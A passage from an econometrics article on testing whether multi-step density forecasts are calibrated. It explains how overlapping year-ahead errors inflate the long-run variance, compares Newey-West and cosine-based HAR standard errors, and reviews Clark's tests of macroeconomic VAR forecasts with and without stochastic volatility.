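and $\rho_k=0$ for $k\ge h$, where no shock is shared.

The cut-off at lag $h$ does not depend on linearity. When the forecaster issues the forecast for period $t$, the outcomes up to period $t-h$ are known, and so are their normalised errors. If the new forecast distribution is correct given that information, $z_t$ is standard normal whatever those earlier errors were. The errors in between belong to forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown, so the forecaster can't adjust for them. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) defines calibration in the same way. Each PIT must be uniform given the PITs at least $h$ periods back, but the dependence between closer PITs is unrestricted.

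Year-ahead forecast errors may therefore be correlated at lags 1 to 3, but not from lag 4 onward. The strength of the permitted correlation depends on the target. GDP growth over a year is an average, but Clark's year-ahead forecasts of unemployment and the federal funds rate are for the level in the fourth quarter. If such a level follows an AR(1) with coefficient $\phi$, the weights are $1,\phi,\phi^2,\phi^3$, as in an example in *Density forecast transformations* (Mogliani and Odendahl, 2024). (That paper then computes correlations between different horizons of a single forecast, which differ from the ones here.) The table uses coefficients of 0.25 for growth and 0.8 for levels, the values on which Clark centred the models' priors.

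| What the forecast is for | Lag 1 | Lag 2 | Lag 3 | Lag 4 | Long-run variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average growth over four quarters, independent shocks | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Average growth over four quarters, $\phi=0.25$ | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Level in the fourth quarter, $\phi=0.8$ | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Growth in the fourth quarter alone, $\phi=0.25$ | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.7 |

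The first three rows are similar enough that the simple model is a good guide for all of Clark's year-ahead targets. The last row differs because forecasts of a single distant quarter overlap little if growth has little persistence. A reader therefore needs to know more than "four quarters ahead" to judge how much autocorrelation to expect.

The short lags still provide some information. A moving average of order three cannot have an autocorrelation above about 0.81 at lag 1, or above 0.5 at lags 2 and 3. The standard error at lag 2 is about 0.1 in the simple model, so an estimate of 0.75 there would be evidence of a fault. But the errors of a correct forecast of average growth already have autocorrelations at or near these limits, so a mild fault would be hard to detect.

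### Ninety-six errors that count as twenty-four

Overlap also affects every average computed from the errors. Write $\gamma_k$ for the covariance between values of a series $k$ periods apart. The long-run variance is the ordinary variance plus twice the sum of the autocovariances,

$$\Omega=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma_k,$$

and the average of $T$ values has a variance of about $\Omega/T$. For independent data the sum is zero and this is the familiar formula. For the year-ahead errors of the simple model,

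$$\Omega_z=1+2(0.75+0.50+0.25)=4.$$

The mean of 96 quarterly errors then has a variance of $4/96=1/24$, the same as the mean of 24 independent errors. Its standard error is 0.20, rather than the 0.10 it would be if all 96 errors were independent.

The figure of 24 is the number of separate years in 96 quarters. Averaging the errors of those 24 years uses each quarterly shock once. Averaging all 96 overlapping errors uses nearly every shock four times and divides by a number four times as large, so the two averages are almost equal. Issuing the year-ahead forecast every quarter rather than once a year therefore adds practically nothing to what is known about its bias.

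In the linear case $\Omega_z=(\sum b_i)^2/\sum b_i^2$, which cannot exceed $h$. For correct one-year-ahead forecasts with quarterly data, the maximum is therefore 4, reached when all four shocks have equal weight. For monthly forecasts of inflation over the next twelve months, $\Omega_z$ can reach 12. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) uses 470 monthly US forecasts at its shortest horizon. At the twelve-month horizon, that many forecasts could provide as little information about bias as 40 independent ones.

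For the variance of the errors the loss is smaller. If two standard normal variables have correlation $r$, their squares have covariance $2r^2$, and a single square has variance 2. The autocorrelations of $z^2$ are thus the squares of those of $z$: 0.5625, 0.25 and 0.0625. The long-run variance is

$$\Omega_{z^2}=2\left[1+2(0.5625+0.25+0.0625)\right]=2\times 2.75=5.5,$$

compared with 2 for independent errors. Knüppel gives the general versions of both results, the sum of the autocovariances for $z$ and twice the sum of their squares for $z^2$. Dividing 96 by 2.75 gives about 35, so the overlapping forecasts are worth 35 independent ones for judging the width of the distributions, 11 more than one forecast a year would provide. The squares of overlapping errors are less alike than the errors themselves, and the extra forecasts add some information for that reason.

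These results depend on the moving-average pattern. Fitting an AR(1) to the year-ahead errors gives the wrong long-run variance. With a coefficient of 0.75, the AR(1)'s autocorrelations fade gradually and are still 0.32 at lag 4, where the true value is zero. Its long-run variance is $(1+0.75)/(1-0.75)=7$ instead of 4, so a test of the mean based on it would reject too rarely. Estimators such as Newey-West avoid this particular mistake because they do not assume an autoregression.

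### Tests that remain valid at one year

Since a correct forecaster's errors are uncorrelated from lag 4 onward, the direct test is to estimate the correlation between $z_t$ and $z_{t-4}$. The correlation shows whether last year's error, which had just become known when the forecaster made the new forecast, helps to predict the new forecast's error. A positive value has the same meaning as in Clark's regression, except that here the forecaster has failed to learn from a whole year's error.

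The estimated correlation is an average of the products $z_tz_{t-4}$, and overlap makes neighbouring products correlated too. In the simple model, products $j$ quarters apart have covariance $\rho_j^2$, so the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(1+2\sum_{j=1}^{3}\rho_j^2\right)=\frac{2.75}{96},$$

which gives a standard error of 0.17. A correlation must be beyond 0.33 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Most software draws its bands at $\pm 2/\sqrt{T}$, which assumes a standard error of 0.10. Anyone who used those bands at lag 4 would reject a correct forecaster about 24 percent of the time.

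The test also works as a regression of $z_t$ on a constant and $z_{t-4}$, but the standard errors must then allow for overlap, which the robust standard errors from Clark's one-quarter test do not. The same calculation for $z_t^2$ gives a standard error of about 0.14 at lag 4.

Looking at lags 5, 6 and 7 as well adds very little to the weak evidence at lag 4, because the estimates at neighbouring lags are highly correlated. In the simple model, the correlation between the estimates at lags 4 and 5 is $2.5/2.75\approx 0.91$, so several high bars in a row on a correlogram are little more evidence than one. This correlation also makes a Ljung-Box test invalid for overlapping errors, even if it starts at lag 4, because the test adds up the squared autocorrelations as if they were independent.

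Revisions to real-time data can give even a correct forecaster's errors a slight correlation at lag 4. Clark counts the second available estimate of growth as the outcome. For 1985, that estimate normally appeared a quarter after the data vintage used to forecast 1986. The forecaster knew only the first estimate of growth in the last quarter of 1985, so the error for 1985 contains a revision that was still to come. If that revision is related to growth in 1986, the errors for the two years can be correlated. Moving to lag 5 avoids the problem with almost no loss.

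Another valid approach is to keep one forecast a year, for instance those made in the first quarter. These forecasts cover years that do not overlap, so Clark's AR(1) regression needs no adjustment. However, only 24 errors remain, so the standard error rises to 0.20 and a coefficient must exceed 0.40 in absolute value to be significant. There are also four possible series, one for each starting quarter, and their results can differ. A researcher could test all four and report only the most striking result. The lag-4 correlation of the full series avoids this choice by pooling the pairs of errors one year apart from all four series, and it is also more precise.

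The loss of power depends heavily on the fault. Two forecasters might both assume that quarterly growth is a constant plus independent shocks. For the first, growth follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.3, so a surprise has mostly faded within two or three quarters. For the second, a fifth of the variance of quarterly growth comes from a slow component, such as a drifting trend, that keeps 90 percent of its value from one quarter to the next, and the rest is noise. The table shows the true autocorrelation that each test is designed to detect and, in brackets, its size as a multiple of the corresponding standard error above.

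| Test, with 24 years of forecasts | Standard error | Short-lived fault | Slow fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead, lag 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 (2.9) | 0.18 (1.8) |
| One year ahead, every quarter, lag 4 | 0.17 | 0.10 (0.6) | 0.35 (2.1) |
| One year ahead, one forecast a year, lag 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 (0.5) | 0.35 (1.7) |

The one-quarter test would usually detect the short-lived fault, but the year-ahead tests almost never would. For the slow fault, the year-ahead test at lag 4 is at least as good as the one-quarter test. Averaging growth over four quarters cancels much of the noise, so the slow component accounts for nearly half of the variance of the year-ahead errors. These comparisons slightly overstate how often all three tests would detect a fault, because estimated autocorrelations tend to fall below the true ones in short samples, especially for slow-moving series.

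The short-lived fault still affects errors at one year, however. When quarterly surprises tend to repeat, annual growth varies more than it would with independent quarters, and the first forecaster's year-ahead errors have a variance of about 1.55 instead of 1. As Mogliani and Odendahl explain, a forecaster who builds an annual distribution from quarterly ones and ignores the positive correlation between quarters gets tails that are too thin. Autocorrelation missed at the quarterly horizon therefore leads mainly to understated uncertainty at the annual horizon, which the variance test can detect.

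The remaining option is to use annual data throughout, so that the model makes one forecast a year, one step ahead. Any autocorrelation in its errors is then a fault. The sample size is again 24, and the standard error is 0.20. The larger drawback is that this tests a different model. A 20-year estimation window contains 20 observations instead of 80, and the forecaster can no longer use what happened within the year. The result therefore provides little evidence about a quarterly model such as Clark's.

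Annual data can also overlap. Growth from one fourth quarter to the next is an average of four quarterly rates, none of which enter the following year's figure. But many annual series compare the average level of GDP in one year with the average level in the year before. That growth rate depends on seven quarterly rates, with weights proportional to 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the first three rates belong to the previous year. Even if quarterly growth is independent, the annual figures then have an autocorrelation of $10/44\approx 0.23$. A correct annual model allows for this, so its errors are still uncorrelated. The AR(1) test would be right to reject a model that assumes independent years, even though the autocorrelation comes from averaging the data and not from the economy.

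### Has anyone tested the long lags?

In 2011, Knüppel wrote that the independence of errors at least $h$ periods apart could be tested in principle, but "in practice this is apparently never done". Studies of multi-step forecasts mostly tested only whether the distribution of the errors was right. One reason, which Knüppel cites from the econometricians Valentina Corradi and Norman Swanson, is that it is useful to know whether a density is calibrated even if the forecaster has not used all the available information. The climatological forecaster described earlier could be calibrated in this sense and still make errors that are correlated beyond the horizon. A significant correlation at lag 4 therefore shows that the forecaster ignored useful information, but the PIT histogram can still be flat.

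Knüppel also noticed that several studies report p-values from tests that assume independent errors even though the forecasts are multi-step. The true size of those tests is unknown, so it is unclear what their p-values mean.

*Temporal Dependence in Multi-Step Density Forecasting Models* (Dowd, 2007) proposed tests that allow for the dependence between multi-step errors and also check whether it has the right form. The method starts from a known dependence structure in the variable being forecast, which implies a particular and often simple structure for the transformed errors. In the model of independent quarterly shocks, for example, one could test for autocorrelations of 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25 at the first three lags instead of discarding them. This uses more of the data than a lag-4 test, but a rejection could also mean that the assumed structure was wrong. Dowd applied the tests to the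 Bank of England's inflation fan charts. In another article on those charts, *Backtesting the RPIX inflation fan charts*, Dowd examined nine horizons and expected independent errors only at the first, which covers the current quarter.

Later authors have mostly noted the difficulty or worked around it. *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2015) points out that dependence among nearby multi-step PITs complicates tests of uniformity and independence, and considers only one-period-ahead forecasts.

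*Mixing it up* (2024) reports independence tests for longer horizons. It compares seven models of US inflation at horizons from 1 to 12 quarters and applies a Ljung-Box test to the PITs and to their second moment. At the 5 percent level, at least one of the two tests rejects independence for three of the seven models at one quarter, five at four quarters and six at twelve. The description of the test mentions no adjustment for overlap. Without one, rejections would become more common at longer horizons even if every forecast were correct, so the pattern cannot show that the models adjust to new information more slowly at longer horizons. The targets are single quarters rather than annual averages, which should keep the overlap moderate if inflation has little persistence, but quarterly inflation is often persistent.

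Grob and colleagues come closer to the right null hypothesis. Theirs is that each PIT is uniform given all PITs at least $h$ months back, which rules out dependence at lags of $h$ months or more. To test it at twelve months, they split the forecasts into twelve non-overlapping series, much like keeping one forecast a year for each starting month, and combine the results in a sequential test. But they test against beta distributions fitted to all the earlier PITs in the same series, and these describe PITs that are too high, too low, too spread out or too concentrated. The test would therefore detect a long spell of bias, but it could easily miss errors that tend to repeat from one year to the next and balance out over time.

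## Testing for a mean of zero and a variance of one

The tests for bias and width both compare a sample average with the value that correct forecasts imply, and divide the difference by a standard error. The standard error has to allow for the overlap between year-ahead forecasts, and most of the difficulties below come from estimating it.

### Two regressions on a constant

The mean test regresses the normalised errors on a constant and nothing else:

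$$z_t=a+u_t,\qquad \text{null hypothesis } a=0.$$

The least-squares estimate of $a$ is simply the sample mean. Writing the test as a regression is useful because standard software can then adjust the standard error for autocorrelation. The variance test does the same with the squared error minus one:

$$z_t^2-1=b+v_t,\qquad \text{null hypothesis } b=0.$$

Here the estimate of $b$ is the average of $z^2$ minus one. If the forecasts are correct and the errors are independent, $z$ has variance 1 and $z^2$ has variance 2, so the standard errors are $1/\sqrt T$ for the mean of $z$ and $\sqrt{2/T}$ for the estimate of $b$. For the 95 one-quarter-ahead forecasts in Clark's study, they are 0.10 and 0.15.

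A mean below zero indicates over-forecasting, because outcomes were below the forecasts on average. The mean is in units of the forecaster's stated standard deviation, so if that is 1.5 points, a mean of $-0.30$ corresponds to growth forecasts that were 0.45 points too high on average. If the spread is right, about 62 percent of outcomes then fall below the forecast median instead of half. For unemployment, a negative mean would indicate that the forecaster was too pessimistic.

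Normalised errors are measured in predictive standard deviations, so wide predictive distributions can make a bias look smaller than it is. One of Clark's constant-variance models overpredicted quarterly GDP growth by an average of 0.71 points, and adding stochastic volatility cut this to 0.39, a fall of 45 percent. The mean normalised error shrank by only 30 percent, from $-0.23$ to $-0.16$, because the model with stochastic volatility had narrower predictive distributions, which made the same error larger in normalised terms. Doubling every predictive standard deviation would halve the mean of $z$ without reducing the bias. The t-statistic would stay the same if its standard error were estimated from the data, because that would halve too.

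A variance below one means that the distributions were too wide, and a variance above one that they were too narrow. The forecaster could have corrected the width by multiplying every predictive standard deviation by the square root of the variance. At a variance of 0.5, this factor is about 0.71, and the 68 percent ranges contained about 84 percent of outcomes. At a variance of 2, the factor is 1.41, and the ranges contained only 52 percent.

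Hauzenberger, Huber and Onorante (2020), in *Combining Shrinkage and Sparsity in Conjugate Vector Autoregressive Models*, set near-zero coefficients in large VARs to exactly zero, which removes the uncertainty about those coefficients from the forecast. This often improved density forecasts of US data, but it could make the predictive variance too small in turbulent periods such as the global financial crisis.

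### How bias gets into the variance

The average of $z^2$ is not quite a variance. It equals the variance around the sample mean plus the square of that mean:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t^2=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(z_t-\bar z)^2+\bar z^2.$$

Bias can therefore hide distributions that are too wide. If the errors have a mean of $-0.5$ and a variance of 0.75 around it, their average square is 1, and the test of the average square will not detect either problem. Bias can also make distributions of the right width look too narrow. If the mean is $-0.5$ and the variance is 1, the average square is 1.25. It would be a mistake to respond by widening the distributions, which only need to move down by half a predictive standard deviation.

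Clark found the masking effect in the interval forecasts. A constant-variance model estimated on a rolling window produced 70 percent intervals for the federal funds rate. At one quarter ahead, these contained 92.6 percent of outcomes, so they were far too wide. At two years ahead, they contained 70.5 percent, but 27.3 percent of outcomes fell below the interval and only 2.2 percent above it. The two-year forecasts were too high by 1.25 percentage points on average. Clark concluded that the intervals were probably still too wide, and that the bias had pushed enough outcomes below them to bring coverage close to 70 percent.

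Clark's table of normalised errors is slightly ambiguous about whether it reports the variance or the average square. The column heading is "variance", but the notes describe a regression of the squared error on a constant, which estimates the average square. The two differ by the square of the mean, which is small for most entries. The difference is largest for GDP growth forecasts from a constant-variance model, where the mean normalised error is $-0.334$ and its square is 0.11. The reported variance is 0.506, so those forecast distributions were too wide on either reading.

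The simplest remedy is to report the mean, the average square and the variance around the mean together. Regressing $(z_t-\bar z)^2-1$ on a constant tests the variance around the mean. In large samples, the same standard error applies under the null. In small samples, subtracting the sample mean lowers the estimate by about the variance of that mean. For 96 overlapping year-ahead errors, this is $4/96\approx0.04$, so a perfect forecaster would have an expected sample variance of about 0.96.

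### The Newey-West standard error, step by step

The usual way to allow for autocorrelation is to estimate the long-run variance from the data, using the method Whitney Newey and Kenneth West published in 1987. Let $x_t$ be the series under test, either $z_t$ or $z_t^2-1$.

1. Subtract the sample mean $\bar x$ from every value.
2. Compute the sample autocovariances, $\hat\gamma_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T-j}(x_t-\bar x)(x_{t+j}-\bar x)$, starting with the variance $\hat\gamma_0$.
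3. Choose the number of lags $L$ to include.
4. Give the autocovariance at lag $j$ the weight $1-\frac{j}{L+1}$, which falls in a straight line and reaches zero at lag $L+1$.
5. Add them up: $\hat\Omega=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{j=1}^{L}\left(1-\frac{j}{L+1}\right)\hat\gamma_j$.
6. The standard error of $\bar x$ is $\sqrt{\hat\Omega/T}$, and the t-statistic is $\bar x$ divided by it.

The declining weights guarantee that $\hat\Omega$ is never negative. If every lag up to $L$ had a weight of one, negative sample autocovariances could make the estimated variance negative, and the standard error could not be computed. The drawback is that weights below one also shrink the contribution of genuine autocovariances.

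Clark used 5 lags in the test of the mean and 3 in the test of the variance. A correct forecaster's errors need no lags at a one-quarter horizon, but including them keeps other faults from being mistaken for bias or wrong width. One model's errors for the federal funds rate have a mean of $-0.165$, a variance of 0.200 and an AR(1) coefficient of 0.67. If a researcher treated these errors as independent, the p-value for the mean would be about 0.0003. Clark's p-value of 0.022 is much weaker evidence of bias, because errors that persist for several quarters can easily have an average that differs from zero even if the forecasts are unbiased.

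The squares can have the same problem. For unemployment, the normalised errors from one constant-variance model have a variance of 0.648 with a p-value of 0.037, which implies a standard error of about 0.17. If the errors were independent and normal with that variance, the standard error would be 0.09. Fat tails or clustering of large errors could explain the difference, and a test that didn't allow for them would have rejected a variance of one far more strongly than the data justify.

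These lag lengths are too short for year-ahead errors. In the simple model of independent quarterly growth, the true long-run variance of $z$ is 4, but with 5 lags the estimator aims at

$$1+2\left(\tfrac56\times0.75+\tfrac46\times0.50+\tfrac36\times0.25\right)\approx3.2.$$

For the squares, the long-run variance is 2.75 times the ordinary variance, but with 3 lags the estimator aims at

$$1+2\left(\tfrac34\times0.5625+\tfrac24\times0.25+\tfrac14\times0.0625\right)\approx2.1.$$

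The standard errors are then 11 or 12 percent too small, so a test meant to reject a correct forecaster 5 percent of the time rejects one about 8 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other choices.

| Lags | Mean: captured of 4 | Mean: false rejections | Squares: captured of 2.75 | Squares: false rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.75 | 10.4% | 2.13 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 3.17 | 8.1% | 2.33 | 7.1% |
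| 6 | 3.29 | 7.6% | 2.39 | 6.8% |
| 12 | 3.62 | 6.2% | 2.56 | 5.9% |

Clark used six lags for other statistics at the one-year horizon, following a rule of 1.5 times the horizon. Choosing $L$ automatically gives a similar answer. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) describes a version of Newey-West that picks $L$ using a rough first estimate of the autocovariances. With 96 observations and the true autocovariances of the simple model, that formula gives 6 lags for the errors and 4 for their squares.

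The table is also too optimistic, because its figures are calculated as if the estimator equalled its target. Step 1 subtracts the sample mean, which is calculated from the same data, so the remaining deviations are too small. This lowers every autocovariance by about $\Omega/T$, and the estimate of $\Omega$ by about $\Omega(L+1)/T$. Adding lags reduces the downward bias from the declining weights but increases the downward bias from subtracting the mean. For 96 year-ahead errors, the average estimate is about 2.9 with 5 lags. It peaks at about 3.1 with around 10 lags and then falls, so no choice of $L$ brings it near 4.

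### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster has issued 96 quarterly forecasts of growth over the coming year. The normalised errors have a mean of $-0.30$ and an average square of 1.40, so growth tended to be lower than forecast and the errors were larger than the distributions implied. If the forecast distributions are correct and the errors are independent, the standard errors of the mean and the average square are $1/\sqrt{96}=0.102$ and $\sqrt{2/96}=0.144$. Allowing for the overlap between forecasts raises them to $\sqrt{4/96}=0.204$ and $\sqrt{5.5/96}=0.239$.

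| | Estimate | t, ignoring overlap | p-value | t, allowing for overlap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.30 | −2.9 | 0.003 | −1.5 | 0.14 |
| Average square minus 1 | 0.40 | 2.8 | 0.006 | 1.7 | 0.09 |

Once the tests account for overlap, neither rejects at the 5 percent level. A researcher who ignored overlap would have reported that the forecaster was biased and overconfident, each at the 1 percent level.

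Nor does the result show that the forecasts are unbiased. A 95 percent confidence interval for the mean runs from about $-0.70$ to $0.10$. With a predictive standard deviation of 1.5 points, that range includes forecasts that are a full point too high on average and forecasts that are slightly too low. In the earlier decomposition, the squared mean accounts for 0.09 of the excess of 0.40. The variance around the mean is therefore 1.31, and most of the excess would come from predictive distributions that are too narrow.

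The standard errors in the table are calculated under the null hypothesis that the forecaster's distributions are correct. A researcher could instead estimate them from the data, for example with the Newey-West method. They would then be larger, because the errors have a variance of 1.31 rather than 1. If the errors are normal and have the simple model's autocorrelations, the t-statistic for the mean becomes about $-1.3$, and the one for the squares falls from 1.7 to about $1.2$. The conclusion is the same here, but a difference as large as the one for the squares could change it in other cases.

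### More lags and larger critical values

A standard error estimated from 96 correlated observations is itself uncertain, yet the usual critical value of 1.96 treats it as known. Econometricians have spent much of the past two decades on this problem. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, turned that work into two recommendations. (HAR stands for heteroskedasticity- and autocorrelation-robust.)

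One is to keep Newey-West but use many more lags, with a larger critical value to match. They set the truncation parameter $S$, which is one more than the number of lags, to $1.3\sqrt T$. The critical value depends on $b=S/T$, the share of the sample that the lags span. This is the "fixed-$b$" approach: the theory holds $b$ constant as the sample grows, so the noise in the estimated variance never vanishes from the calculation. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, give a formula for a two-sided 5 percent test:

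$$1.9600+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3.$$

For 96 errors, $S$ rounds up to 13, which means 12 lags. Then $b$ is 0.135 and the critical value is 2.37.

The other recommended estimator uses cosine waves instead of autocovariances. It multiplies the series by a cosine that completes half a cycle over the sample, adds up the products, scales the total by $\sqrt{2/T}$ and squares it. It then repeats this with a cosine that completes a full cycle, then one and a half, and so on. Each squared total is a separate estimate of the long-run variance, because slow movements in a series make its average uncertain. The final estimate averages the first $0.4\,T^{2/3}$ of them, which is 8 for 96 errors. The fastest of these 8 waves takes six years to complete a cycle, much longer than the one-year overlap. The t-statistic has approximately a Student-t distribution with 8 degrees of freedom, so the critical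 value is 2.31, from an ordinary t table.

Both rules are a compromise, because more lags or fewer cosines bring the false rejection rate closer to 5 percent but reduce power. Lazarus and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the squared error in the false rejection rate and the squared loss of power, with 90 percent of the weight on the first, for a series that follows an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7. By the two measures of dependence in their formulas, overlapping year-ahead errors resemble an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.4 to 0.5, well inside the range they had in mind. Under their large-sample approximation, a 5 percent mean test on the 96 errors has a true false rejection rate of about 6.1 percent with the wide Newey-West estimator and 5.3 percent with the cosines.

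Simulations support the cosine figure more than the Newey-West one. Lazarus and colleagues fitted a model to 207 quarterly US macroeconomic series, generated artificial samples of 200 observations from it, and tested a true hypothesis about each series' mean. For 95 percent of the series, the cosine test rejected the hypothesis at most 6 percent of the time, the wide Newey-West test at most 8 percent, and a test using a common textbook rule, which gives 3 lags for a sample of 96, at most 16 percent. Compared with an ideal test that uses the true long-run variance, each recommended test lost at most about 8 percentage points of power, and the textbook test lost at most about 3.

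Most of this evidence is more relevant to the mean test than to the variance test. Lazarus and colleagues also found similar results for non-normal series, but the most skewed of these had a skewness of 0.8, while squared normal errors have a skewness of 2.8. So it is less certain how well the new critical values work for $z^2$ in samples of 96.

Using more lags without the larger critical value makes the test reject a true null too often. Shin and Schor simulated tests that compare two forecasts, which also work by testing whether a series has a mean of zero. In one design the dependence ends just before the forecast horizon, as it does for the errors of correct forecasts. With 75 forecasts at a three-period horizon, ordinary Newey-West rejected a true null 9.6 percent of the time. The wide version rejected 11.9 percent of the time with the usual critical value of 1.96, and 5.1 percent of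 the time with fixed-$b$ critical values. After they adjusted all the tests to have the same size, the wide version had at least as much power as ordinary Newey-West in most of their short-sample comparisons.

They also give an example where this changes the result. Over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, professional forecasters seem to predict current-quarter US growth better than a forecast of no change. The wide Newey-West statistic is 2.26, which is significant against the critical value of 1.96 but not against the fixed-$b$ value of 2.64.

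If dependence ends at lag 3, as the theory of overlapping forecasts implies, the researcher can instead give lags 1 to 3 full weight and ignore the rest. For the 96 errors, the average estimate of $\Omega$ is then about 3.7, much better than 2.9. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a small correction for this method, which shrinks the t-statistic by about 4 percent here. Clark and McCracken compared several such methods in simulated tests of forecast accuracy with a nominal size of 10 percent. With 40 four-quarter-ahead forecasts and three extra predictors, tests using Newey-West with 6 lags rejected 14.9 percent of the time, and those using the Harvey correction 11.2 percent. For eight-quarter-ahead forecasts, with 12 Newey-West lags, the rates rose to 20.2 and 15.7 percent.

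The full-weight method assumes that the errors are uncorrelated from lag 4 onward, which is one of the properties a density forecast check is meant to test. If a forecaster reacts slowly to news and the errors persist for longer than a year, the standard error will be too small, and the mean test will partly reflect autocorrelation rather than bias. The cosine method needs no cut-off, so it is the safer default when the mean test should detect little besides bias.

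Applied researchers have been slow to adopt these methods. Sun wrote in *Comments on “HAR Inference”* that the new tests are more accurate than the classical ones and just as easy to use, but that theory had influenced practice less than it should have. Software is less of an obstacle now. *New package on SSC* announces harreg, a Stata add-on that uses the cosine estimator by default, and Shin and Schor's R package includes both recommended tests.

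### How large a fault must be before the tests find it

A test with the right size can still have little power. Suppose a forecaster's distributions are somewhat too wide, so that the true variance of the normalised errors is 0.8, and there are 95 independent one-quarter-ahead errors. The standard error under the null is $\sqrt{2/95}=0.145$, so a 5 percent test rejects if the average square is below 0.716 or above 1.284. Under the true variance, the average square has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of $0.8\times0.145=0.116$. It falls below 0.716, leading the test to detect the fault, only about 24 percent of the time.

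The next table extends the calculation to other faults and to 96 overlapping year-ahead errors. It uses the standard errors of a correct forecaster and assumes that the forecast errors are normal. The rows for the mean assume a variance of one, and the rows for the variance assume a mean of zero.

| True fault | Power, 95 one-quarter errors | Power, 96 year-ahead errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of −0.3 | 83% | 31% |
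| Mean of −0.5 | over 99% | 69% |
| Variance of 0.5 | over 99% | 63% |
| Variance of 0.8 | 24% | 6% |
| Variance of 1.25 | 41% | 22% |
| Variance of 1.5 | 84% | 50% |

At the one-year horizon, a variance of 0.8 is practically undetectable, since the test rejects it barely more often than it rejects a correct model. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 350 independent errors, or nearly 90 years of one-quarter-ahead forecasts. With year-ahead forecasts issued every quarter, it would take about 240 years. Bias is easier to detect, but a year-ahead forecaster's average error would still have to be 0.57 predictive standard deviations for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, that means overpredicting annual growth by an average of almost 0.9 points.

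Estimating the standard error from the data makes the variance test better at detecting distributions that are too wide and worse at detecting ones that are too narrow. When the errors happen to be small, their squares vary less, so the estimated standard error shrinks and the t-statistic moves further from zero; the opposite happens when the errors are large. For 95 independent normal errors, the power against a variance of 0.8 rises from 24 to about 45 percent, while the power against 1.25 falls from 41 to about 20 percent. Part of the gain arises because the test now wrongly finds a correct forecaster's distributions too wide about 5 percent of the time, and too narrow less than 1 percent of the time. Clark's regression estimates its standard error in this way, which suits a study of models suspected of overstating uncertainty. A central bank that worries about understating uncertainty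 would do better to use the standard error implied by the null hypothesis.

With so little power, a confidence interval is more informative than whether the test rejects. For one-quarter-ahead GDP growth, the normalised errors from Clark's rolling model with stochastic volatility have a variance of 0.851, and the test does not reject (p = 0.186). The p-value implies a standard error of about 0.11 and a 95 percent interval from roughly 0.63 to 1.07. That interval covers predictive standard deviations from about a quarter too large to slightly too small.

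## What the tests found in real forecasts

Clark's three separate tests cover only one-quarter-ahead errors, so the year-ahead evidence comes from interval coverage, log scores and later studies with other models. Models that assumed a constant variance usually produced forecast distributions that were too wide after the Great Moderation. Allowing the variance to change over time corrected most of this at one quarter ahead. At one year ahead the correction was less reliable, and for interest rates it often made the distributions too narrow.

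### Eight models, one quarter ahead

The forecasts cover GDP growth, unemployment, inflation in the GDP price index and the federal funds rate, with outcomes from 1985 to the third quarter of 2008. Clark compared eight model versions:

- Two versions treat each variable alone, one with constant variance and one with stochastic volatility. Growth, for example, depends on its own last two values, and the inflation forecast is the average of the past four quarters.
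- Two are ordinary VARs with constant variance, one recursive, with data since 1961, and one with the rolling 80-quarter window.
- Four are "steady-state" VARs, recursive and rolling, each with constant variance and with stochastic volatility. They measure unemployment, inflation and the funds rate as deviations from slow-moving trends, and they start from a belief about where each variable settles in the long run. Growth, for instance, settles near 3 percent.

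The table compares the recursive steady-state model with and without stochastic volatility. The p-values are in brackets.

| One quarter ahead | Variance, constant | Variance, stochastic | Mean, constant | Mean, stochastic | AR(1), constant | AR(1), stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.443 (0.000) | 0.852 (0.223) | −0.226 (0.021) | −0.158 (0.215) | 0.310 (0.001) | 0.189 (0.065) |
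| Unemployment | 0.555 (0.001) | 0.921 (0.614) | 0.096 (0.406) | 0.024 (0.856) | 0.393 (0.001) | 0.203 (0.079) |
| Inflation | 0.636 (0.000) | 1.030 (0.805) | −0.065 (0.269) | −0.089 (0.265) | −0.198 (0.051) | −0.124 (0.206) |
| Federal funds rate | 0.205 (0.000) | 0.848 (0.361) | −0.159 (0.034) | −0.225 (0.097) | 0.674 (0.000) | 0.494 (0.000) |

With constant variance, every forecast distribution was too wide. The normalised errors for the funds rate had a variance of 0.205, so the predictive standard deviations were about 2.2 times as large as the errors justified. With stochastic volatility, none of the four variances differed significantly from one.

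The funds rate forecasts were less well calibrated than their normalised error variance of 0.848 suggests. The p-value of 0.361 implies a 95 percent interval for the variance from about 0.52 to 1.17, so the distributions could have been much too wide. Clark's coverage test also suggests they were too wide, because the 70 percent intervals from the same model contained 80 percent of outcomes (p = 0.015). Normal errors with a variance of 0.848 would have put only 74 percent inside. The errors probably included many small ones and a few large ones that pulled the variance towards one.

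Stochastic volatility reduced the size of the average error for the funds rate by a third, from −0.164 to −0.110 percentage points. But the mean normalised error moved further from zero, because the predictive distributions narrowed by an even larger proportion.

Dropping old data is a simpler way to handle a change in volatility. In the steady-state model with constant variance, moving to the rolling window raised the variance of the normalised errors for inflation from 0.636 to 0.880, and the test does not reject a variance of 1. For the other three variables, the variances rose only to between 0.407 and 0.648. The window made much less difference when the model included stochastic volatility.

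The single-variable models show that most of the improvement came from letting the variance change. Their normalised errors had variances from 0.269 to 0.482 with constant variance and from 0.832 to 1.069 with stochastic volatility. With stochastic volatility, Berkowitz's joint test rejected only the funds rate forecasts. Stochastic volatility was therefore enough to get the width about right one quarter ahead, without the trends or the links between variables.

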